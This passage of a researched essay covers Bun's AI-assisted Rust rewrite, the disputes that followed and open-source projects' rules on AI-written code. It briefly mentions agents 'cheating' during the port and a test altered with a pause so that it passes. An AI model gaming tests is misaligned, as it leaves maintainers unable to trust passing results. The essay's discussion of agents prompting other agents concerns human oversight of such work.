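In his best technical objection, he asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests were good enough to justify merging a million unreviewed lines. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks the tests catch everything, but the port only had to be about as good as the Zig version. Tests that had missed some of the old bugs could still show that most of Bun's behavior hadn't changed. They were weakest at catching new kinds of bugs that the translation created and nobody had thought to test for, such as the vanishing assertion.

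Other critics doubted the tests for a different reason. One commenter on the pull request found that a test now included a pause, which made it pass. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any tests. Both claims can be true, because changing a test is different from skipping or deleting it. A pause may be a harmless fix for a test that depends on timing, or it may hide a real fault, and only someone who knows the code can tell which.

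Kelley also argues that Rust gets credit it doesn't deserve. Sumner attributes a speed gain of 2% to 5% to a technique for optimizing code across languages, but Kelley replies that Zig had supported the technique all along. He says the same of the work that made Bun's program file smaller. Kelley seems largely right, and Sumner partly concedes the point about size by blaming much of the excess on Bun's overuse of one Zig feature. The gains help users, but they are poor evidence for choosing Rust and have little bearing on whether the AI translated the code correctly.

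Sumner and Kelley have a more basic disagreement about how to get rid of bugs. Sumner presents a choice between strict style rules and a language that enforces the rules. Kelley says projects eliminate bugs by spending time on them, as the makers of the Zig database TigerBeetle do. A memory leak that Sumner describes counts against Kelley here. Each time a program used Bun to bundle code, about 3 MB of memory leaked. Someone had written a fix in Zig, but the team didn't merge it because it was hard to be confident in the fix without automatic cleanup. The team fixed the leak in Rust, and memory use after 2,000 builds fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB.

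Before the port, the maintainers lacked the confidence to merge a useful change to their own code, and the new language's rules gave them some. A port may therefore make maintainers better at judging certain changes even if it leaves them less familiar with the code.

Two of Kelley's points remain open. Sumner writes that Bun ran automated searches for crashes around the clock before the rewrite. Kelley calls this a fabrication because the team had told him on calls that it ran no such searches. The calls seem to have ended around the time of the acquisition, so the team may have started afterward, but only its records could show whether it did. Kelley also asks how long Bun now takes to compile, since he can rebuild Zig's similarly large compiler in 90 milliseconds after a small edit. Sumner's account doesn't give a figure. Developers often learn how code works by changing it and seeing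 what happens, so a slow build could make Bun's code harder to learn.

### What happened after the merge

Anthropic put the Rust version into Claude Code on June 17, about five weeks after the merge. Sumner reports that startup was 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". In *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, Willison (2026) reports finding 563 Rust file names in his own copy of Claude Code, along with the number of an unreleased Bun version. The translated code was soon running on a very large number of computers without obvious trouble. That is impressive, but Claude Code is a single application, and other programs use Bun in ways it doesn't.

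The `unsafe` blocks bothered many critics because Rust's guarantees don't apply inside them. nlsmdn counted about 13,000 in Bun, roughly twice as many per line of code as in Deno, another JavaScript runtime that uses Rust. Piirainen concludes in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the rewrite failed to deliver the memory safety that motivated it. Sumner answers that these blocks contain only about 4% of the Rust code, and that 78% of them are a single line, typically a call to one of the C or C++ libraries that Bun needs anyway. A mistake in one of these blocks can still corrupt memory that the rest of the code uses, but maintainers can at least search for `unsafe` to find the places to inspect, which wasn't possible in Zig.

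The official release took much longer than the translation. Sumner had promised version 1.4 for July 7 but kept postponing it until August 20, a hundred days after the last Zig version. Piirainen collected the announcements along with users' increasingly sarcastic replies. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, suspects that people who quote the $165,000 are underestimating the cost, because it leaves out the machines that ran the tests and all the AI work after the merge. Sumner labels the figure as pre-merge, but few people who repeat it mention this.

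The team was also adding a great deal to Bun, so the delay doesn't show that the port was bad. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), the official announcement, lists over 2,900 fixed issues, 1,517 more passing tests from Node.js's own suite, and built-in tools for images and browser automation. A small program on Linux starts in 5.1 milliseconds instead of 10.9, and servers use 13% to 48% less memory at their peak. The announcement attributes much of the saving in memory and processor time to a different memory allocator and better-timed garbage collection, so the port accounts for only part of the gains.

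Updates have continued quickly. *Bun v1.4.1* (Jarred, 2026), from September 4, fixed 202 issues, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026), from October 10, fixed another 166. Such long lists of fixes may mean that the software has many bugs or that the team is good at finding them.

Reports from users are better evidence. Trigger.dev, a company that runs background tasks for other developers, moved from Bun 1.3.3 to 1.4.4. *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026), from October 30, reports 41% less memory per container and 18% faster starts over 20 runs. The company's old setup also ran Node.js in each container, so dropping Node.js may explain part of the difference. Trigger.dev warned customers that an open regression in Bun's HTTP/2 client affects some Google Cloud tools, and told those who rely on these tools to stay on the old version for now.

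エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese upgrade log from mid-November, describes moving two small projects to Bun 1.4. Four things broke, including a function that had been renamed and a settings file that Bun now read more strictly. The developer could fix all four by changing a little of their own code.

Bun 1.4 seems to work about as well as the Zig version and in many ways better. It's harder to say whether it crashes less, which was the point of the rewrite, because nobody seems to have published crash rates for the same programs on both versions. Prisma, which makes database tools, reported that the Rust version fixed its memory leaks and a connection failure, but Sumner chose that quote for his own post.

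### Claude prompting Claude

The eleven-day port and the work that followed it raise different problems for oversight, though people usually discuss them together:

| | The port | Work since the port |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The same behavior in a new language | Bug fixes, new features and redesigned modules |
| Who prompts the agents | Sumner | Mostly other agents |
| What the agents can compare their code with | The Zig version and Bun's tests | Node.js's tests or another program, if there is one |
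| Value of knowing the Zig version | High | Lower with each redesign |

In August, Piirainen quoted Sumner as saying that "most of Bun's PRs come from Claude prompting Claude". An account named robobun, which submits the agents' work, made about 15,800 commits in a month, while Sumner made 790. Robobun averaged one commit every three minutes, though some of its commits may belong to unmerged pull requests. Lockwood counted 1,277 open robobun pull requests on July 9 and 2,475 on July 27. By mid-August, the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests from all sources.

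A queue of this size is less unfair when it holds agents' work rather than volunteers', because agents aren't bothered by waiting. It may even be a sign of restraint, if people are holding back changes they haven't looked at. Sumner describes one such process: an automated search finds a crash in one of Bun's parsers, Claude writes a fix, and a person reviews it. By July, this had produced only about 15 pull requests, which people can easily read, but nobody could read thousands with the same care. If agents also decide which changes are worth making, the maintainers lose some control over the project's direction.

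Meanwhile, maintainers' knowledge of the old Zig code is becoming less useful. The announcement of Bun 1.4 marks the modules for the web protocols HTTP and HTTP/2 as rewritten, so a maintainer who knew the Zig versions can't assume the new ones work the same way. The regression that Trigger.dev warned about is in the HTTP/2 client, so it may well come from this later rewrite rather than from the port, although the company doesn't say what caused it.

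Bun is also taking in other projects' code. Version 1.4.3 includes a port of typescript-go, TypeScript's type checker, and TypeScript.fm's *Prettier in Bun, Deno's Spiritual Successor, and Extraction Models Are A Thing* (2026) mentions a port of the code formatter Prettier in version 1.4.4. Sumner doesn't say how much of the type checker AI wrote, but he describes careful testing. The port passes all 51,210 of TypeScript's conformance checks. Sumner thought these weren't enough, so the team also deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and compared the errors that Bun and typescript-go reported.

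That is a very good way to find out whether a copy behaves like the original. But the people who know why a type checker works the way it does are on the TypeScript team, and Sumner's argument about the port doesn't apply to them. Bun's maintainers, who have to look after the copy, can have agents port TypeScript's later changes too, and this may work for years without anyone at Bun learning how type checking works.

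### A working program and an untested team

Gergely says repeating what Sumner did requires a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work. With these in place, AI can translate a large program well enough for wide use, and much faster than most programmers would have believed a year earlier. Kelley admits he didn't think the technology was ready. Willison (2026) calls the work "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

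Sumner could write a good porting guide and notice when the agents were cheating because he had spent five years building Bun. His success supports the view that understanding the code makes AI more useful, and gives no reason to think a team can do without that understanding. If the engineers who join Bun now mostly supervise agents that prompt other agents, it is unclear who could direct the next rewrite.

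Bun's maintainers haven't yet had to show that they can maintain the code without Claude, because it has nearly always been available. They may understand the Rust code as well as Sumner says, or they may be relying on the model more than they realize, and the software would look the same to users either way. Access to a model isn't guaranteed. In June, as Gergely mentions, US export controls made Fable unavailable. Anthropic's own staff may have kept access, but outsiders lost it. Bun is still open source, and anyone who dislikes its direction can copy the code and start their own version. Without a model as strong as the one that wrote it, they would have to learn some 780,000 lines of Rust mostly by reading, with the old Zig version as their best guide.

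## The rules projects have set for AI-written contributions

Bun's maintainers get most of their pull requests from agents, while Zig bars contributors from using a chatbot even to correct their spelling. Most projects with rules on AI fall somewhere in between. Maintainers may want a rule to protect their understanding of the code, their time, the project's legal position or its community, and a rule that protects one of these well may do little for the others.

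### How common the rules are

Most popular projects have no written rule on AI. In 2026, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* searched the contribution guidelines of 1,000 of the most-starred active repositories on GitHub and found AI policies in 118. Of these 118, 51% welcome AI-assisted contributions, 27% permit them without encouraging them, and 22% discourage or ban them. Among the same 118, 51% require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 74% require a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the work and answers for it. The search may have missed rules that projects keep elsewhere, such as on a wiki.

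*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examines the rules that 67 well-known projects and communities had in force in February 2026. Fourteen prohibit AI-written contributions, 40 accept them under AI-specific conditions, and 13 apply the same quality standards whatever tools people use. Of the 40, 43% ban some kinds of AI contribution, such as pull requests written entirely by AI. The researchers found 37 of the projects by going through GitHub's 800 most-starred repositories and the other 30 by following links from those, so these figures don't show how common each approach is in open source generally.

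Kate Holterhoff of the analyst firm RedMonk has compiled the broadest list of open-source organizations and their AI policies. It covered 32 organizations when she published *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* on February 26, 2026, and later grew to 86 or 87 (the dashboard shows both numbers), 72 of them with a formal policy. Most of these policies allow AI-assisted contributions, and RedMonk finds that they put more weight on code quality and reviewers' workload than on copyright.

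Since the end of June, some projects have restricted AI-written contributions while others have allowed them. The game engine Godot announced much stricter rules. OpenJDK, the main open-source version of Java, banned AI-generated code, while NetworkManager, which handles network connections on Linux, decided to allow it. vmorecloud's *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable* (2026) reports that Debian's developers chose to allow AI as long as contributors remain fully accountable. Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) reports that in November Libreboot, which makes free software for starting up computers, replaced a total ban with a policy of reducing AI-generated code and allowing exceptions when necessary. nyalldawson's *Add QEP428* proposed a strict ban for the mapping program QGIS.

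### Bans

Zig, Gentoo, NetBSD and QEMU have had some of the best-known bans on AI-written contributions. Zig's has become stricter, Gentoo's and NetBSD's appear unchanged, and QEMU's no longer covers small changes.

Zig's *Code of Conduct* bans posting code or prose from a language model in the project's own spaces, paraphrasing that output, and using a model to edit or translate one's text. It also bans using a model to find bugs and talking about chatbots in those spaces. The earlier version, which the programming site DEV Community quotes, applied the ban only to issues, pull requests and comments on the bug tracker.

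Loris Cro, who works for Zig's foundation, explains the ban in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026). Maintainers could often make a change themselves with less effort than it takes to help a newcomer finish it, but they help because they are betting that the newcomer will stay, learn the codebase and contribute enough to justify the effort. Cro calls this contributor poker, since in poker "you play the person, not the cards". Most of the AI-written submissions Zig received were bad bets. Some didn't compile, some were 10,000-line submissions from first-time contributors, and some came from people who denied using AI while passing on a model's mistaken replies. Cro grants that a good contributor could use AI, but thinks it irrational to bet on AI users when so many other people want to contribute.

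Of the reasons projects give for banning AI, Zig's has the most to do with oversight, because it concerns who will know the code in five years. It also depends on the odds of finding the contributors Zig wants among programmers who don't use AI. If nearly all programmers come to use it, Zig will have fewer people to choose from, and the ban may start to keep out the contributors it was meant to find.

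The NetBSD operating system's ban on code from language models is about copyright. Since May 2024, its developers have had to presume that such code is "tainted", and they may commit it only with prior written approval from the core team (*Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website*, 2024; also quoted by Yang and colleagues, 2026). The first of NetBSD's commit guidelines, "Commit only code you are familiar with", does more for oversight and applies whether a person or a model wrote the code.

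The council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, had a wider range of reasons for its ban. Górny (2024), in *AI policy approved*, announced that the council had voted unanimously to forbid any content created with the help of AI language tools. According to heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*, Górny had objected to AI on grounds of copyright, quality and ethics, including its energy use and its effect on IT workers. He accepted that language models can help people who know what they are doing, but didn't trust that all contributors do. The council can revisit the ban for a tool that raises none of these concerns. Better models could resolve the concern about quality, but not those about energy use or the source of the training data, so the ban may last.

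QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, used to decline any contribution its developers believed contained AI-generated content. They thought nobody could truthfully sign the Developer's Certificate of Origin for such code, the same objection that critics raised at Node.js. Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, argued in May that a total ban had become harder to justify as the tools improved, and that projects that accepted AI code had not run into serious legal trouble. Because a model might still reproduce somebody's code, he wanted to allow AI only where QEMU could easily remove the result: mechanical changes, tests, documentation, and bug fixes of up to 20 lines.

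Bonzini's limits were meant partly to address legal concerns and partly to keep the volume of reviewing sustainable, but they would also help maintainers keep up with the code. A 20-line fix is usually easy to understand, and maintainers would have to agree before anyone used AI on code that the rest of QEMU depends on.

Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, liked the part about documentation least. He wrote that code at least has to compile and pass tests, whereas only people can check documentation. He also pointed out that comments and documentation ideally record what the developers intended, and that this is lost if a model generates the text from the code. The project would then have intent debt, even though its documentation would appear to record the developers' intent. Michael Tsirkin replied that AI is a great help to people who aren't native speakers of English.

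RedMonk finds that projects with strict rules for AI-written code often make exceptions for documentation. These exceptions make sense if the projects are worried about crashes or copyright, but they are bad for oversight, because future maintainers may have to rely entirely on the documentation to learn why the code was written as it was.

QEMU adopted new rules in December, according to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Contributors may now submit AI-generated code if they label it and take responsibility for it. The rules don't yet allow large AI-generated changes, because the developers couldn't agree on them. Contributors must also write their own messages to maintainers, though they may use AI to correct the grammar. This rule partly addresses both Maydell's concern and Tsirkin's.

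Godot moved closer to a ban for much the same reason as Zig. In *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (June 30, 2026), the Godot Foundation announced that it would require people to write all code themselves and use AI only for menial work such as code completion. It already automatically bans contributors from the repository for vibe coding. The foundation doesn't trust heavy users of AI to understand their code well enough to fix it. It also argues that reviewing is tedious but rewarding when it teaches a possible future maintainer, and demoralizing when the feedback goes to a machine. Feedback can improve an agent's work, as it did when Jarred Sumner changed the instructions for Bun's agents, but it doesn't give the project another person who knows the code.

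If people obey a ban on AI-written code, a person has written each line, and in most of the experiments people understood code at least somewhat better when they had written it themselves. Other people may still not understand the code. Zig's maintainers, for example, have to learn a contributor's code by reviewing it, and they lose the contributor's knowledge of it if the contributor leaves and nobody else has kept up.

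### Disclosure

The Linux kernel tried a disclosure rule for about six months. In late 2025, its developers had agreed that people must take responsibility for their patches and disclose the tools they used. They had also agreed that they didn't want purely machine-generated patches. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that written rules followed with Linux 7.0, and that their author, Sasha Levin, had not promised to enforce them. Contributors had to name the AI in an "Assisted-by" line, which became part of the change's permanent record.

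By July, at least one maintainer was deleting these disclosure lines before accepting patches. Brauner (2026, *coding-assistants*) wanted to stop naming specific models because doing so gave proprietary software companies free advertising and was of little use to reviewers. In the Linux kernel mailing list's *coding-assistants* thread, one developer called the lines noise and doubted that anyone would enforce more detailed ones. The maintainers decided to drop the requirement at a summit in Prague on October 8, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). A week later, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still described the change as a proposal.

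Kernel maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but they now prefer to read it in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches to reviewers. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that when someone finds a terrible defect in the kernel, nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI wrote the code. This is a loss for anyone studying how AI-written code holds up over the years. A maintainer who has to fix the defect loses less, because they need to know why the code works the way it does, and they can't learn that from the name of a model.

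Projects usually ask contributors to disclose AI use so that reviewers can decide how closely to look. Yang and colleagues note that Spec Kit, a GitHub project for writing software specifications, gives this reason. Fedora, another Linux distribution, and MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices, also ask for disclosure. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* found that many rules are vague about when contributors must disclose, with phrases such as "a significant portion". The database ClickHouse doesn't require disclosure because it considers AI an ordinary tool, like a keyboard.

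QEMU's label seems more useful than most. Under Bonzini's proposal, contributors would write "AI-used-for:" followed by the tasks they used AI for, such as code, tests, documentation or research, and wouldn't have to name the model. If someone lists both code and tests, the reviewer knows to put less trust in passing tests. But the reviewer still can't tell from the label how well the contributor understands the code or the tests.

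Disclosing AI use mainly helps reviewers spend their time well. Maintainers who see the label may read the change more carefully or ask more questions, which may help them understand it better. They may also close the pull request because of the label, in which case nobody learns anything from it.

### A duty to understand and explain

Some projects allow AI but require contributors to understand the result. Under Ghostty's policy, which *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* reproduces in part, people should not contribute if they can't explain, without AI's help, what their changes do and how they interact with the larger system. Docusaurus, a documentation website builder, asks contributors to be able to explain every line. uv, a Python package manager, bans autonomous agents and requires a person who understands the AI's work. LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler parts,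 has a similar human-in-the-loop policy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that maintains several open-source tools, requires contributors to understand the code they submit and to write comments and documentation themselves.

Ghostty's version is better for oversight than requiring contributors to explain every line. The contributor who submitted the cache in the invented web server example could have learned to explain each line of the sorting routine, including how it compares two addresses, without noticing that the order affects pages built from other pages. They would have had to think about that effect to explain how the code interacts with the rest of the server.

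Rules of this kind address understanding more directly than the others, but they cover only the contributor's understanding, which maintainers gain only if the contributor shares it. Some projects therefore also regulate how contributors communicate with maintainers. Yang and colleagues quote the maintainers of Jaeger, a tool that traces requests through large software systems, who call code review "a discussion between people, not bots". CloudNativePG, which runs databases on clusters of computers, never accepts "The AI generated it" as an answer. Maintainers of the code checker typescript-eslint don't want to end up "effectively babysitting someone's Claude instance via the code review process".

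These rules also cover little of what happens after the merge. Cro mentions that Zig expects contributors to take responsibility for their code for a while afterward, and Godot wants contributors who are willing to fix their code when needed. A volunteer can still stop answering at any time, and the project can then no longer draw on their understanding of the code.

### Limits on who may submit

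curl had paid people for finding security holes for six years before Daniel Stenberg ended its bug bounty in January 2026. InfoQ reports that it had paid out $86,000. By 2025, about 20% of submissions were AI-generated, and only 5% of all submissions were valid. So at least three-quarters of submissions were invalid without having been identified as AI-generated, which suggests that the money attracted bad reports of every kind and AI made them easier to write.

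Stenberg later said that slop reports had stopped by April, which fits the idea that the bounty had attracted them, but AI tools were also getting better at finding real vulnerabilities. In *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, QEMU developer Bennée (2026) links a sharp rise in the project's bug reports, which began around March, to improved models. Ending the bounty probably saved curl's maintainers time, but it did not directly affect how well they understood their code. The project still accepts code written with AI on the same terms as any other code.

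Part of the problem at tldraw came from inside the project. InfoQ reports that Steve Ruiz's own AI scripts had been writing poor task descriptions, which contributors gave to their AI tools, and those tools produced pull requests based on hallucinations. Ruiz closed the project to outside pull requests and said this was temporary, until GitHub offered better tools for managing contributions. In February 2026, GitHub added settings that let projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators.

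Less drastic limits still let newcomers contribute. Jaeger, like DataFusion, caps how many pull requests a new contributor may have open at once. Mitchell Hashimoto of Ghostty created Vouch, a system that lets projects require someone to vouch for newcomers before they can take part. Under Godot's new rules, anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs permission to add a feature or restructure much code. The Godot Foundation hopes newcomers will first learn the codebase by fixing bugs and working on documentation, as many maintainers did.

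These limits mostly protect maintainers' time, and projects can often enforce them automatically because software can count pull requests, though it can't check whether people understand them. A requirement to discuss a change in advance is almost as easy to check and gives maintainers more oversight. The machine learning library PyTorch requires every pull request to have a matching issue, and CloudNativePG asks contributors to agree on the design of bigger changes first. Maintainers then learn the idea behind a change while they can still influence it. OCaml's developers had wanted that chance before they received 13,000 lines of code.

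### Rules that are hard to enforce

Gentoo and NetBSD may have trouble detecting violations of their bans. Holterhoff expects detection to become practically impossible within a year or two, according to InfoQ. Bennée writes that slop has become harder to identify as bug reports have grown more plausible, and that one account filed 120 seemingly valid issues within minutes. Another report ran to nearly 4,000 words and included its own test program. After reading it for a while, a developer could work out that QEMU may stop if someone tampers with the data it receives when a virtual machine moves from one computer to another, but an expert would still have to decide whether this mattered.

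Cro thinks this objection misses the point of Zig's ban, because maintainers are judging a person over many contributions. A model may write one convincing pull request, but in several cases the discussion that followed revealed that the contributor had used AI. This is a good answer to concerns about oversight, because a contributor who secretly used AI but could discuss the code competently for years might never be found out, but would also be the kind of person Zig is looking for. It does little to address legal concerns, since copied code remains copied however well the contributor understands it.

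Zig also tried to reduce violations by moving from GitHub to Codeberg, a rival hosting site. Yang and colleagues note that its maintainers expected fewer violations on Codeberg because GitHub had been heavily promoting its AI tools.

In *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, GNOME developer Petridis (2026) argues that the point of an AI policy is to shape social norms. People follow many rules that nobody checks, especially in a community they want to belong to. Norms probably have much less influence on someone who sends pull requests to dozens of projects in an afternoon and never comes back. Few contributors in the study of slop pull requests disclosed their use of AI from the start, but nobody seems to know how often people disclose it in general.

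A rule can still save time when somebody clearly breaks it, because maintainers can point to the rule instead of arguing about the code.

### What the rules cost

Mandatory disclosure can leave honest contributors worse off than dishonest ones. If two newcomers submit the same AI-assisted patch and only one discloses the AI use, that one may get extra questions or a quick rejection. Yang and colleagues call for research into whether disclosure rules bias maintainers in this way.

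*Human Responsible* (2026), a template from AI Contribution Policies that any project may copy, avoids the problem by forbidding notes about AI tools entirely. Contributors can use whatever tools they like on their own computers but must be able to explain their code line by line. Maintainers may close any contribution they believe is AI-generated, and they don't have to explain in detail. The template includes an apology in advance to well-meaning people whom maintainers misjudge. Newcomers are the most likely to be misjudged, since maintainers have better evidence than writing style for people they have worked with for years.

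Language rules also affect some people more than others. Zig's contributors may write in their native language and let readers translate it. That is fairer than demanding perfect English, but a newcomer may reasonably doubt that busy maintainers will translate a long technical argument from Vietnamese. QEMU and Godot are more accommodating, since QEMU allows AI to correct text that a person wrote and Godot accepts machine translations.

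A ban can also keep useful work out of a project, though Bun's faster version of the Zig compiler is a weak example, since Zig's maintainers might have rejected it anyway. Zig's ban on using AI to find bugs may do more harm. People now use AI to write good security reports for curl, but Zig's rules bar anyone who finds a security hole this way from reporting it, even though the maintainers could confirm the hole and write the fix themselves without losing any understanding of their code.

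Zig loses less by turning away code than some projects would, because its maintainers already receive more pull requests than they can review. Cro admits that some good ones have waited so long that their contributors may have lost interest. More code doesn't help such a project much unless it also brings more people who can review. In a small project with one tired maintainer, a ban may leave bugs unfixed.

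### Whether the rules bind maintainers

Maintainers' own AI-written code matters most for oversight, because everyone else relies on them to explain it. The rules treat it very differently:

| Rule | Whether it covers maintainers' own code |
|---|---|
| Zig's and Gentoo's bans | Yes, with no stated exemption |
| NetBSD's ban | Yes, unless the core team approves in writing |
| Godot's rule that people write the code | Yes, it applies to all code |
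| QEMU's labels | Yes, they apply to whoever submits the code |
| Ghostty's ban on unapproved AI code | Mainly outsiders; many maintainers use AI daily |
| Limits at tldraw, Jaeger and DataFusion | No, they apply only to outsiders or newcomers |

The strictest projects' rules also cover their own developers. NetBSD's rule is written for them, since only developers with special access can commit code. Projects that allow AI usually put the duties on whoever submits a change, which can include a maintainer, but they wrote many of these rules with outside contributors in mind. uv is unusual in mentioning the responsibilities of both contributors and maintainers. Its maintainers tell contributors that they remain responsible for what they publish, and add that "we are responsible for any code we merge and release".

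Maintainers also have to enforce the rules on one another. An earlier version of QEMU's rules, quoted in QEMU's *docs/code-provenance*, didn't let maintainers grant exceptions for their own patches. The proposal from May dropped this restriction and let each maintainer decide whether to accept larger AI-written changes as experiments. Maydell objected that if the aim was to limit the damage from copied code, the whole project should keep to the same limits. The same reasoning applies to understanding the code, because a maintainer who is comfortable with a feature that nobody else in the project understands may not be the best judge of whether the project can take it on.

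Linus Torvalds opposes special rules for AI. Slashdot reports that he compares a ban to getting rid of text editors, and says he simply expects kernel developers to "understand what they are doing". In October, he submitted ten patches to speed up the kernel when many processors read the same file. Claude Code wrote the code, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, and he ran the speed tests himself. Reviewers found a race condition (a bug that depends on the timing of parallel operations) and had concerns about how the patches affected the way the kernel frees memory. Torvalds then handed the work to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same bottleneck before.

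None of this required an AI rule. Reviewers questioned the code even though the project's founder had submitted it, and someone who already knew the problem took it over. But the kernel has many specialists who are willing to disagree with Torvalds. A project with three maintainers who rarely read one another's code couldn't count on the same result.

None of the AI rules in the table requires a second maintainer to understand an AI-written feature. Godot comes closest because it requires a person to review and approve every pull request, but approving code takes less understanding than maintaining it. Node.js's rule for large pull requests, which also covers insiders, has the same weakness. To protect its oversight, a project could add to such a rule that, before the merge, a maintainer other than the author must explain the design and say how they would change it.
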